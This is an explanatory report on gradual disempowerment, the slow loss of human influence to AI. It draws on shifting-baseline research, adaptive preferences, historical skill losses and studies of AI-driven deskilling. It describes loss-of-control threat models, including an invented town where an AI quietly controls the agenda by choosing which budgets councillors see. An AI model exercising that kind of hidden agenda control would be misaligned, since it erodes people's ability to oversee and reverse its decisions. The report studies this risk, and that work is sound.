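# Shifting baselines, adaptive preferences and the gradual loss of human influence to AI

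## Gradual disempowerment and the problem of loss that nobody regrets

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. Influence here means people's ability, alone or together, to change what happens to them and to their institutions. *Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is the best-known statement of the idea. It argues that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could lead to a loss of influence that people could not in practice reverse. It classes that outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential, or drastically and permanently reduces it, whether or not people survive.

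The paper first circulated in January 2025. Some readers thought it had found an underrated danger, and some thought its scenarios very unlikely. Others, according to a January 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, thought the scenarios likely and not necessarily undesirable. This last reaction is hard to answer. Human influence might be lost slowly while life stays pleasant, and the people who live with the result might not mind, whether because they never noticed, grew used to it or approve. In such a case, which this report calls an unregretted loss, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong, or who would be entitled to say so.

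### Why institutions serve people

People control their institutions partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people also have influence that nobody designed, because institutions depend on human labour and thought. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep its population healthy, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept. Once AI can do the work, institutions depend less on people, which weakens one of the main reasons for treating them well.

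David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, explained the mechanism in the 80,000 Hours interview. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He grants the economists' usual reply about jobs, that comparative advantage should always leave people some profitable work at some wage. But employers consider more than the wage. Firms don't want twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects adults to end up in much the same position, too unreliable to involve in anything important, so that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would look reckless.

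In politics, governments have reason to see citizens without work mostly as people with time to protest. If income comes only from the state, groups have a strong reason to spend that time fighting over their share, and governments that keep sharing power would be at a disadvantage against those that stop. Culture also changes as machines start to produce stories, arguments and norms and pass them to one another, while people spend more of their day talking to machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one domain to contribute to losses in the others, since money shapes public debate and policy, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend.

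All of this could happen even if AI systems obey. Duvenaud thinks faithful AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, because they could warn their users of trouble and help them act together. But he worries that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and that governments may not let citizens have AI good enough to help them organise against the state.

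The account is weakest on ownership. If people own the machines, the profits should go to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he has no decisive argument against humans collecting some small rent forever. He relies instead on historical analogies. The English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings with absolute power became figureheads. A few analogies are weak support for a forecast about everybody, but they do show that a group can hold the formal titles to wealth and power and still lose control of events.

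### Rich, comfortable and no longer steering

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and perhaps become much richer, but have less and less influence over what happens around them. The economy can look excellent by the usual measures while this happens. In absolute disempowerment, people also become materially worse off and may struggle to get basic goods.

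One could lead to the other. Duvenaud describes a possibly long period in which goods and services are cheap and people enjoy their luxury apartments under little pressure. The frightening part comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short and people have to compete for it. On this account, relative disempowerment is a problem because of what follows it, and contentment is dangerous because it leaves people without a warning while they could still act.

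That worry is serious but not puzzling, since people object to going hungry. The puzzle is whether something is still wrong with a world in which people live well indefinitely but decide very little.

Culture makes the question harder, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, because it shapes the preferences by which people judge it. A famine is bad by a standard that the economy didn't set. But if a culture drifts away from what people once cared about, their standards may change with it, and those who live in it will then see nothing wrong.

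When Wiblin asked whether losing control is actually bad, Duvenaud replied that humans should keep control and then decide what they want, which could include a future full of other kinds of beings. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the people to ask are the ones alive before the change. His own estimate of the chance of doom by 2100 depends heavily on the standard used to judge the future. He puts it at 70 to 80 per cent, where doom means the destruction of almost everything he values. He says the figure would be only 5 or 10 per cent if he thought that unrestrained competition among future beings was valuable in itself. His picture of what will probably happen is much the same in both cases.

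### An invented town

A hypothetical town begins to delegate its decisions to an AI system, starting with bus timetables and road repairs and later adding school places, planning permission and the budget. An index of residents' influence starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a year, reaching 20 in year 40. Meanwhile, life becomes more comfortable. Repairs come sooner, taxes fall, and hardly anyone waits to see a doctor.

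In the first year, residents lose a fiftieth of their influence. In year 40, when the index falls from 22 to 20, they lose an eleventh of what remains. The yearly drops look the same on a chart, but each one removes a larger share of the influence residents have left.

The amount of AI in use would be a poor measure for such an index because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, everyone might use AI to write all of their code without losing power in any important sense. The AI also doesn't have to gain whatever the residents lose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists things that people can lose while still getting what they appear to want, including meaningful options, the ability to refuse and a part in governing the systems that structure their choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise emphasizes what humans can no longer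 do, and allows that they may lose control without any AI acquiring it.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, come closer to a usable measure. They find no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making and propose tracking "decisive coalitions", which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. Suppose any five of the town's nine councillors can at first pass a budget. Residents lose influence if human seats on the council disappear, or if passing a budget also comes to require the AI's consent. They also lose it if the councillors keep all their votes but choose between two budgets that the AI has picked for them. People watching from the public gallery would find this agenda control very hard to spot, because the voting would look the same as before.

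Decisions that residents could easily take back still count towards their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction for humanity as a whole in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They hold that people could be permanently disempowered while alive and prosperous. Delegation alone would not do this; people would also have to lose any realistic way of restoring human influence. The 80 points that the town loses therefore stand for influence its residents could not in practice recover, perhaps because the officials who knew how to run things retired long ago and nobody trained successors. One town's loss is not an existential catastrophe, but the example is a small model of a world in which the same thing happens everywhere.

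### Four ways of not minding

When asked in year 40 how things are going, most residents will say they are content. People in four quite different conditions could give that answer.

Some people haven't noticed the loss. They think the town has always worked this way, or that the council still makes the decisions. It would be odd to say they accept a loss they don't know about, and they might stop being content if they looked at the index.

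Others noticed the loss and grew used to it. They remember the public meetings and were annoyed when they stopped, but after some years they no longer wanted them back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for an advanced form of this, in which a person experiences dependence on AI as a preference rather than a deficit, and the cost never becomes obvious. This is a prediction from a theoretical model, so it shows only that this could happen. If it's right, people who have grown used to a loss will sound the same as people who approve of it.

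Approval, strictly speaking, is a judgement. A resident may think that the town is better run now and that councillors were never much good at allocating school places. She has reasons, other people can argue with them, and she may be right. Some evidence suggests that people approve of relying on AI, at least at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare; the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

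Sharma and colleagues leave open whether short-term ratings are a bad guide to what people want in the long run or reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs. The study can't establish how common such regret is, since it mostly measured the potential for harm and examined only single conversations. It does show that the same person can approve of something in the moment and regret it on reflection. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat every loss as disempowering. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but, on their definition, no power that matters.

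Finally, a resident may have chosen the loss knowingly. In year 0 she read the forecast, including the fall in the index, and voted for the contract anyway. Her choice needn't be foolish. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI would be a grave mistake because humans are so selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. But she could consent mainly for herself, and someone who is thirty in year 40 was born too late to vote.

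People can also seem to have knowingly chosen a loss of influence when they have not. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people become "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, in exchange for relief from the fatigue of deciding. People who are tired of deciding may not have thought carefully about what they were giving up.

The same person can pass through more than one of these conditions. The woman who voted for the contract may forget what the town was like before, and someone who got used to the change may later find reasons to approve of it. A satisfaction survey would record all of them as satisfied.

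### The argument that nothing has gone wrong

The case for shrugging at an unregretted loss fits into four lines:

1. A change is a catastrophe only if it is bad for someone.
2. A change is bad for people only if they mind it or would mind it.
3. People who have adapted to lost influence do not mind.
4. So their loss of influence is no catastrophe.

Each premise is somewhat plausible, but taken literally they don't yet yield the conclusion. The second premise is about what people *would* mind, while the third is only about what they *do* mind, and residents who have never seen the index might mind a good deal if they saw it. A defender has to add that adapted people would stay content once they knew the facts. That is believable of people who have grown used to the change or approve of it, but much less so of those who never noticed it. The "someone" in the first premise could also be a resident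 of year 0, who might have been appalled by year 40, and the defender has to explain why that objection doesn't count. The argument therefore needs to settle whether the people before or after a change should judge it, and it doesn't address this.

Opponents of the first premise define catastrophe by lost potential, so on their view a future can be catastrophic even if no particular person is worse off.

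The second premise attracts the most criticism. Adaptive preferences are wants that people form because their options are few, and work on them suggests that not minding a loss may be a symptom of it. Theorists of power add that the surest way to rule people is to shape what they want, and theorists of autonomy ask when a want is a person's own. Others would judge the town by what its residents can do rather than how they feel about it, which also casts doubt on satisfaction surveys as a measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* extends this dispute to AI, where a delegate might serve a person's stated goal faithfully while reducing that person's ability to revise it. If so, a satisfied preference is weak evidence that life is going well, because the system that satisfies the preference also helped to produce it.

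Whether adapted people really don't mind is largely a factual question. Research on shifting baselines explains how they could fail to notice a loss, and the history of lost skills and languages shows whether later generations came to regret such losses. Offering to return control, with nothing given up in exchange, would test how firmly people accept being without it. *When Autonomy Breaks* in effect denies this third premise too, perhaps unintentionally. It predicts that life without autonomy would lose any coherent subjective meaning, and people in that state would presumably feel that something was missing.

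The argument also has defenders, who are strongest on the second premise. Telling informed, contented adults that their lives have gone badly overrules their judgment about their own good, which looks like paternalism, and the critic's attachment to human control may be only status quo bias. Some people even welcome the change in advance. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available.

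## Shifting baselines: how people stop noticing gradual loss

Some of the contented residents in the invented town haven't noticed what they lost. Ecologists know this pattern well from people who fish, farm or walk in a declining landscape. These people tend to judge the landscape against how it looked a few years ago, or when they were young, so they miss much of the decline. A reference point that moves with conditions is called a shifting baseline.

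The landscape architect Ian McHarg gave an early version of the idea in *Design With Nature* (1969), which compared the modern landscape with the one ancient people lived in. Daniel Pauly named the problem in a short 1995 article about his fellow fisheries scientists, who took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. Stocks were smaller by the time the next generation started work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. Laws can build in the same mistake. According to The Solutions Journal, they often require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of about twenty years earlier, when it was already depleted.

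The psychologist Peter Kahn came to a similar idea by talking to children. He recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that he and a co-author interviewed 72 black children in inner-city Houston for a 1995 study. Two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and they could often explain it, but far fewer thought Houston itself had a problem. Kahn's explanation, set out in his University of Washington group's *Environmental generational amnesia*, is that children take the nature they first meet as the norm for healthy nature. This is generational amnesia, though the name is slightly misleading because the children had never known cleaner air and had nothing to forget. The word better fits personal amnesia, which happens within one life when people who knew an earlier state forget it or come to believe that things were always as they are now.

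### What counts as a real case

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the data. If older or more experienced people then perceive more of the change than younger people do, the cause may be generational amnesia. If people who lived through the change think the past was like the present, the cause may be personal amnesia. These conditions keep researchers from treating every complaint that things have changed since the old days as evidence of the syndrome. Papworth's team asked people in a Yorkshire village about the most common birds now and twenty years earlier, checked the answers against bird counts, and found that older villagers knew more about what had changed.

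Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that big fish had once been common.

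Old photographs from Key West, Florida, show a decline of this sort. Charter boats there hang the day's biggest fish on a board so that passengers can pose with them, and one photographer took pictures of the catch from 1956 to 1985. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 865 fish in these photographs and 410 more in new pictures from the same docks in 2007. The average trophy fell from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3. Most of the fall came from small snappers replacing large groupers, though the sharks also shrank to less than half their former length. The price of a trip stayed at 40 to 48 dollars in 2007 money, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Old photographs show decline in predatory fish stocks*. McClenachan didn't survey the passengers, so the steady price may mean that they no longer knew what a big fish was, or only that they were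 paying mainly for a day at sea.

In 2020, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, which used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species, still described the empirical evidence as scarce. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) has since gathered 73 studies from 30 countries, containing 77 measures of how people perceived their environment. Of these measures, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of the 64, older people held the higher baseline. For fish and other natural resources, the count was 22 out of 23.

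The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Soga and Gaston could only count how many studies found a difference in each direction, without accounting for each study's quality or the size of the difference. They also suspect that fisheries researchers were less likely to publish when they found no effect of age. All the studies compared older and younger people at a single time rather than following the same people over time, so the two groups may differ for reasons other than a falling baseline.

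People sometimes notice slow change. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where the river had deteriorated and then partly recovered. Most respondents judged the trends correctly. The length of time they had known the place predicted their knowledge of it, but their age did not. Education and an interest in visiting nature also helped.

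### How fast normal moves

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter to measure how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They picked out the tweets about weather from 2.18 billion sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and compared them week by week with local temperatures. People commented more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but less if their county had already had several years of the same unusual temperatures. After about five years of unusual cold, another cold week no longer drew extra comment. People treated the weather of two to eight years earlier as normal.

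If Americans go on adjusting at this rate, they may never find the climate very strange. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to high-emissions climate projections. In these projections, temperatures rise far above 1981–2010 levels, yet the weather would be cooler than people expected in an average of 26 per cent of years this century.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. The temperatures no longer surprised people but kept lowering their mood, unlike in hedonic adaptation, where reported happiness itself returns towards its earlier level. Similarly, silence about lost influence in the town would be weak evidence that the loss does no harm.

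### A moving reference point in the town

A simple model illustrates how much loss people could fail to notice as their baseline shifts. Suppose residents compare their influence with a reference point that starts at 100. Each year the reference point moves a fraction *a* of the way toward their current influence, and then their influence falls by *d* points. The loss they perceive is the difference between the reference point and their influence.

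The gap grows at first, but a larger gap makes the reference point fall faster. Once the reference point falls by as much each year as influence does, the gap stays the same. At that stage *a* times the gap equals *d*, so the perceived loss settles at *d*/*a*. In the town *d* is 2, so if *a* is 0.25, the perceived loss settles at 8 points.

| Year | Influence | True loss since year 0 | Perceived loss |
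|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 8.0 |

By year 10, residents perceive nearly as much loss as they ever will, although three-quarters of the actual loss is still to come. From then on they are in effect comparing the town with itself four years earlier, a lag within the range that Moore and colleagues found for weather. But weather is only a rough guide to politics, and the result depends heavily on *a*. If the reference point closed only a twentieth of the gap each year, residents in year 40 would perceive a loss of about 35 points.

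Whether people protest also depends on the speed of the loss. Suppose they start to protest when they perceive a loss of 10 points. At 2 points a year, they never protest. At 3 points a year, the perceived loss would eventually settle at 12 points, and protests would begin in year 7. The slower case is an example of creeping normality, in which people accept in small steps a change they would have rejected all at once. Jared Diamond used the term in *Collapse* (2005) to explain how Easter Islanders could have cut down their last trees. In the model, even the perception of a sudden loss fades. If all 80 points went in a single year, residents would perceive the whole loss at first but only 8 points of it eight years later.

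Generational amnesia can happen without anyone forgetting anything. Suppose residents have perfect memories, but each takes the town's level of influence when they were 20 as normal. By year 40, someone who was 20 in year 0 has seen influence fall from 100 to 20, someone who turned 20 in year 25 has seen it fall from 50 to 20, and someone who has just turned 20 has seen no loss. As the oldest residents die, the perceived loss shrinks, though nobody has changed their mind.

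These two versions of the model predict different survey results. With perfect memories, the 60-year-old and the 35-year-old in year 40 would report losses of 80 and 30. If both instead closed a quarter of the gap each year, they would report nearly equal losses of 8.0 and 7.9. The big age differences among Mexican fishers therefore suggest that older people keep their old reference points, at least when an interviewer asks about the past. Moore's Twitter users, by contrast, were choosing what to mention. Someone in the town might remember the old public meetings well when asked but never otherwise bring them up, and a loss that nobody brings up is unlikely to become a political issue.

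### How far the analogy holds

People also perceive declines that never happened. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) uses a combined sample of about 12.5 million people to show that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries did not fall over that period. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to create the illusion. People pay more attention to bad news about others, which makes the present look worse. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better.

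PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023) reports that participants saw no decline in the years before they were born. This fits the memory-based explanation, although the studies could not establish the cause and relied partly on surveys designed for other purposes.

An elderly resident who says "we used to run this place" might therefore be remembering accurately or romanticising. Ecologists face the same difficulty. Soga and Gaston could not rule out that some older respondents imagined a decline, because most of the studies lacked precise historical data. They think this had little effect, since almost all the research took place where nature really was deteriorating. The difficulty is worse for human influence, because real towns lack the index that settles the question in the invented town. Critics of AI who rely on older people's memories need independent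 evidence that those people once had more influence.

Another, more encouraging difference is speed. Fish stocks usually decline over decades. AI can change how an office or a ministry works within a few years, while most of the people who knew the old arrangements are still alive and often still working there. If the town lost 8 points a year instead of 2, it would reach the same level in ten years, and by then residents would perceive a loss of about 30 points, which would be much harder to overlook. Generational amnesia would have little time to develop, except among children, so personal amnesia would have to account for most of any failure to notice the loss.

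Whether people normalise a loss of influence to AI is an empirical question, and anecdotes are weak evidence on it. In EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), Marvin Starominski-Uehara, who teaches at Temple University Japan, describes many students who moved over three years from using AI as a writing assistant to passing on what it wrote, without noticing the change. This is one teacher's impression, without measurements. It also includes some evidence against the idea that people stop noticing, since the students Starominski-Uehara found most disturbing knew that they depended on AI and felt unable to stop.

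The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues can't settle the question either, because it did not track anyone's standards over time. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people every year how much they decide for themselves and how much they used to, then comparing the answers with a record of what they had actually decided. Without data like that, the case relies heavily on evidence about fish and weather.

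### Which baseline is right for human influence?

Even with perfect records, people would have to choose a starting date. Official figures for the river at Harbin give 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. People could accurately describe the 2020 figure as a recovery since 2000 or a loss since the 1970s.

Ecologists at least have some idea of what a reef looks like without fishing. McClenachan cites a Pacific archipelago in which top predators make up 85 per cent of the weight of fish on remote, well-protected reefs and 19 per cent on more heavily fished ones. The Key West photographs start too late to show an untouched reef, since commercial fishing for large groupers there goes back to the 1880s.

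Human influence has no untouched state to use as a baseline, as an unfished reef can be for fish stocks. For most of history, most people were subjects, serfs or slaves, and few had any formal say in their government. A town at 20 points might compare well with a medieval village.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the town's starting level was natural, but it does much less to show that nothing was lost. The effect of delegating to AI is the difference between the influence residents have and the influence they would have had without it. Their influence in year 0 is a convenient approximation of what they would have had, but it could mislead. Suppose that falling turnout and a remote national government would have brought the index down to 70 by year 40 without any AI. Then delegation caused 50 points of the loss, and the other 30 have a different cause. How much influence people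 had in 1400 is irrelevant to this calculation. The fact that serfs had less also doesn't settle whether 20 points is enough for a decent life.

The medieval comparison also leaves out the influence that Kulveit and colleagues argue people have because they are needed. Serfs couldn't vote, but their lords depended on them for the harvest. This kind of influence is far older than elections, and even people without rights have usually had some of it. If AI did all the town's work, residents could have more formal rights than any serf and still be less needed than almost any population before them.

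### Records that would resist the drift

Memories drift, so a town that wanted to know what it had lost would need a more stable record. A researcher on Papworth's team said that nothing could replace long-term independent monitoring (Imperial College London, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, 2009). The town would need to start monitoring before the first decisions go to the AI, keep the original figures, have someone other than the AI or its supplier do the counting, and measure in the same way throughout. McClenachan could work out the size of fish caught in 1957 because the display boards were still the same height fifty years later.

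Votes don't show who controls the agenda, so a useful record would also state who drafted the options, which ones never reached the council, and how often councillors rejected a recommendation. It would also have to show whether residents could still take decisions back from the AI. The surest way to find out would be to run a service without the AI for a week each year and write down what went wrong.

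The way data are presented also affects how people judge gradual change. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year, with the trends matched in strength (the researchers describe the design in *Informing the Boiling Frog*). Those who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were also more likely to perceive a sudden shift, even though the underlying change was gradual.

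The town could use the same method by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the council rejected any of the AI's proposals this year and whether the buses could run tomorrow without it. People would notice answers changing from yes to no more easily than an index falling from 56 to 54. But the change would look more sudden than it was, so the town should publish the index as well.

Noticing a change may not alter many people's beliefs. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, which used 1,605 survey observations, each additional record-breaking day raised people's ratings of the severity of the year's heat by less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale and had no detectable effect on whether they believed in climate change.

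Soga and Gaston also caution that informing people often has limited and short-lived effects. They think the most direct remedy is to restore some nature so that people can experience it themselves. The town could do something similar by returning a few real decisions to residents for a year, including residents too young to have made any before.

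## Skills lost to technology and whether later generations regretted them

People were complaining about skills lost to technology by about 370 BC, when Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*. In the dialogue, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will think themselves wise while knowing very little.

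Plato's King Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory. Few people today could recite an epic, and hardly anyone minds, because books hold far more than a person can remember. His other prediction, that reading would make people feel they know things they don't, is more worrying. If he was right about that too, people won't notice what they have lost, so they can't regret it.

### Lost skills and how people got them back

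The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-western Greenland lost skills that nothing replaced. The historian Kenn Harper writes in *Taissumani, July 10* that by the mid-nineteenth century they no longer had the kayak, the fish spear or the bow and arrow, for reasons that remain unknown. Without boats they spent summers on land, living on food they had stored in spring, and without bows they couldn't hunt caribou. Their numbers were falling, and Explorersweb's *An Inuit Shaman and a Great Migration that Ended in Murder* puts the population at about 140 when migrants from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and reintroduced the lost tools.

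Nobody recorded what the last kayak builders or their children thought about losing the skill. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016) dates the loss to before Europeans first arrived in 1818, so no outsider was there to ask. But the Inughuit took up the kayak again once someone could show them how, which suggests that they had put up with its absence rather than preferred it. They were also lucky to get this help. Harper thinks the migrants' leader, a shaman called Qillarsuaq, probably heard about the Inughuit from a British naval captain he met by chance in 1853. Accounts of the journey disagree on many points, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, but they agree that the Inughuit relearned the skill from people who had never lost it.

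In Igloolik, in Arctic Canada, people objected to the decline in navigation skills while it was still happening. Inuit hunters there found their way by wind, snowdrifts, currents and stars, which took years to learn, and they memorised hundreds of place names. Snowmobiles and GPS receivers let younger hunters travel with much less of this knowledge, and by the mid-1990s people worried that the inexperienced relied too heavily on the technology. In a 2005 study of the change, quoted in Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs argued that a GPS receiver shows travellers where to go without involving them in their surroundings. It can give the right direction and still lead a hunter across thin ice that someone who knew the currents would have avoided.

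Other people raised this concern about younger hunters, so it can't show whether the hunters themselves will regret the change. People in Igloolik could still learn the old methods from those who knew them. Aporta (2005) describes a CD-ROM, on trial in the local high school, that combined maps with photographs of horizons and recordings of people describing trails. The recordings will remain after the speakers have died, though classroom lessons may be a poor substitute for years of travelling with an experienced hunter.

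The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when GPS seemed to have made the sextant obsolete, and brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack satellite signals. The subject was easy to revive because the textbooks and almanacs still existed and merchant officers, whose licences required the method, had kept learning it.

Airline pilots still fly by hand, but autopilots now do most of the flying. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites evidence that pilots' manual flying depends far more on how recently they practised than on their total experience. In 2009 the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. Four years later the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.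 Pilots can recover the skill with simulator time and permission to switch the autopilot off.

Calculators provoked loud protests but little lasting regret over the loss of mental arithmetic. In 1986 some American teachers picketed a national mathematics conference over calculators in schools. The same year, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold some back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, cites a fall of only 5.6 per cent in international mathematics scores over two decades as a sign that calculators do little harm, though scores can fall for many reasons. England reconsidered and banned calculators from its national tests for 11-year-olds from 2014, which was easy to do because schools had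 never stopped teaching arithmetic.

### Regretted losses are easier to find

Most of these cases involve some regret, partly because people who regret losing a skill start campaigns and set up courses, while a skill that nobody misses leaves little trace. Suppose people lost 1,000 skills and later regretted losing 100 of them. If 80 of those 100 left a record, and 45 of the other 900 did, a historian would find 125 cases and conclude that people regret 64 per cent of their losses, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

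Some serious losses also leave no record of regret. If the Inughuit had died out in the 1850s, no descendants would have been left to miss the kayak. People whose great-grandparents gave up a skill may also know too little about it to want it back. A handful of famous cases therefore can't show how often people regret losing skills.

These cases are better evidence about whether lost skills can be recovered. Each time, some people still had the skill, whether Baffin Islanders, Inuit elders, merchant officers or primary school teachers. If AI replaced a skill everywhere at about the same time, there might be nobody left who had it, and people would have to relearn it from books, recordings or the AI itself.

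### Losing the skill and losing the judgment

Sharma and colleagues see no harm in navigating by GPS instead of by the stars, because they hold that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

This seems right for a weekend sailor in good weather, who still chooses where to go and gets there. It is less convincing for a warship when an enemy has faked the satellite signal. The screen shows the wrong position, and a navigator without a sextant may have no independent way to check it. Her beliefs about where she is are false, so she is disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition. They could reply that the enemy disempowered her, not the loss of the skill. But a navigator who still took star sights would have had a good chance of catching the error.

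The study's definition also concerns what actually happens to people rather than what they could do if something went wrong. Under that definition, a navigator who can use a sextant and one who can't are equally empowered on an ordinary day. This was a reasonable choice for a study of single conversations, but it leaves out people's ability to take back control, which is central to gradual disempowerment.

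*Reframing AI Loss of Control* proposes a stricter test: delegation can be harmless if the delegate is reliable and people need the lost skill in few important situations. GPS passes this test for most drivers. But someone has to be able to tell whether the delegate is reliable, and people could lose the judgment to do so along with the skill.

Suppose a shopkeeper uses a calculator to multiply 48 by 52, but types 502 instead of 52 and gets 24,096. If she has forgotten long multiplication but can still estimate, she knows the answer should be around 2,500 and tries again. If she can't estimate either, she charges the customer nearly ten times too much. The calculator can replace long multiplication, but it can't detect that she typed the wrong number.

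Judgment may also fade sooner than manual skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument, all of which a pilot needs to do when automation goes wrong. The sample was small, and the result is hard to reconcile with the evidence that manual flying depends on recent practice.

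GPS may cause a similar loss. *The enrichment paradox* cites a study in which people who used GPS more over three years tended to lose more spatial memory, with a correlation of −0.68. That correlation is based on only 13 people, but if it holds up, drivers may be losing some of the sense of place that would help them notice a wrong route.

In the invented town, residents can safely forget how to draw up a bus timetable as long as the buses run. It would be much more serious if nobody could tell a bad budget from a good one, or think of an option the AI had left out. Residents might still have the formal power to reject the AI's proposals but no longer know when to use it.

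### Evidence on AI and skill loss

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark likely growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the system arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

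With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. If the doctors had lost skill, the AI may have made up for only about half the loss, though the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be due to chance.

The fall may have other causes. The patients before and after differed, and the clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more people from waiting lists. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that there are no figures on how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse. This last objection is weak, because the number fell by a fifth and narrowly missed statistical significance.

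Later work has not confirmed the loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in unaided detection.

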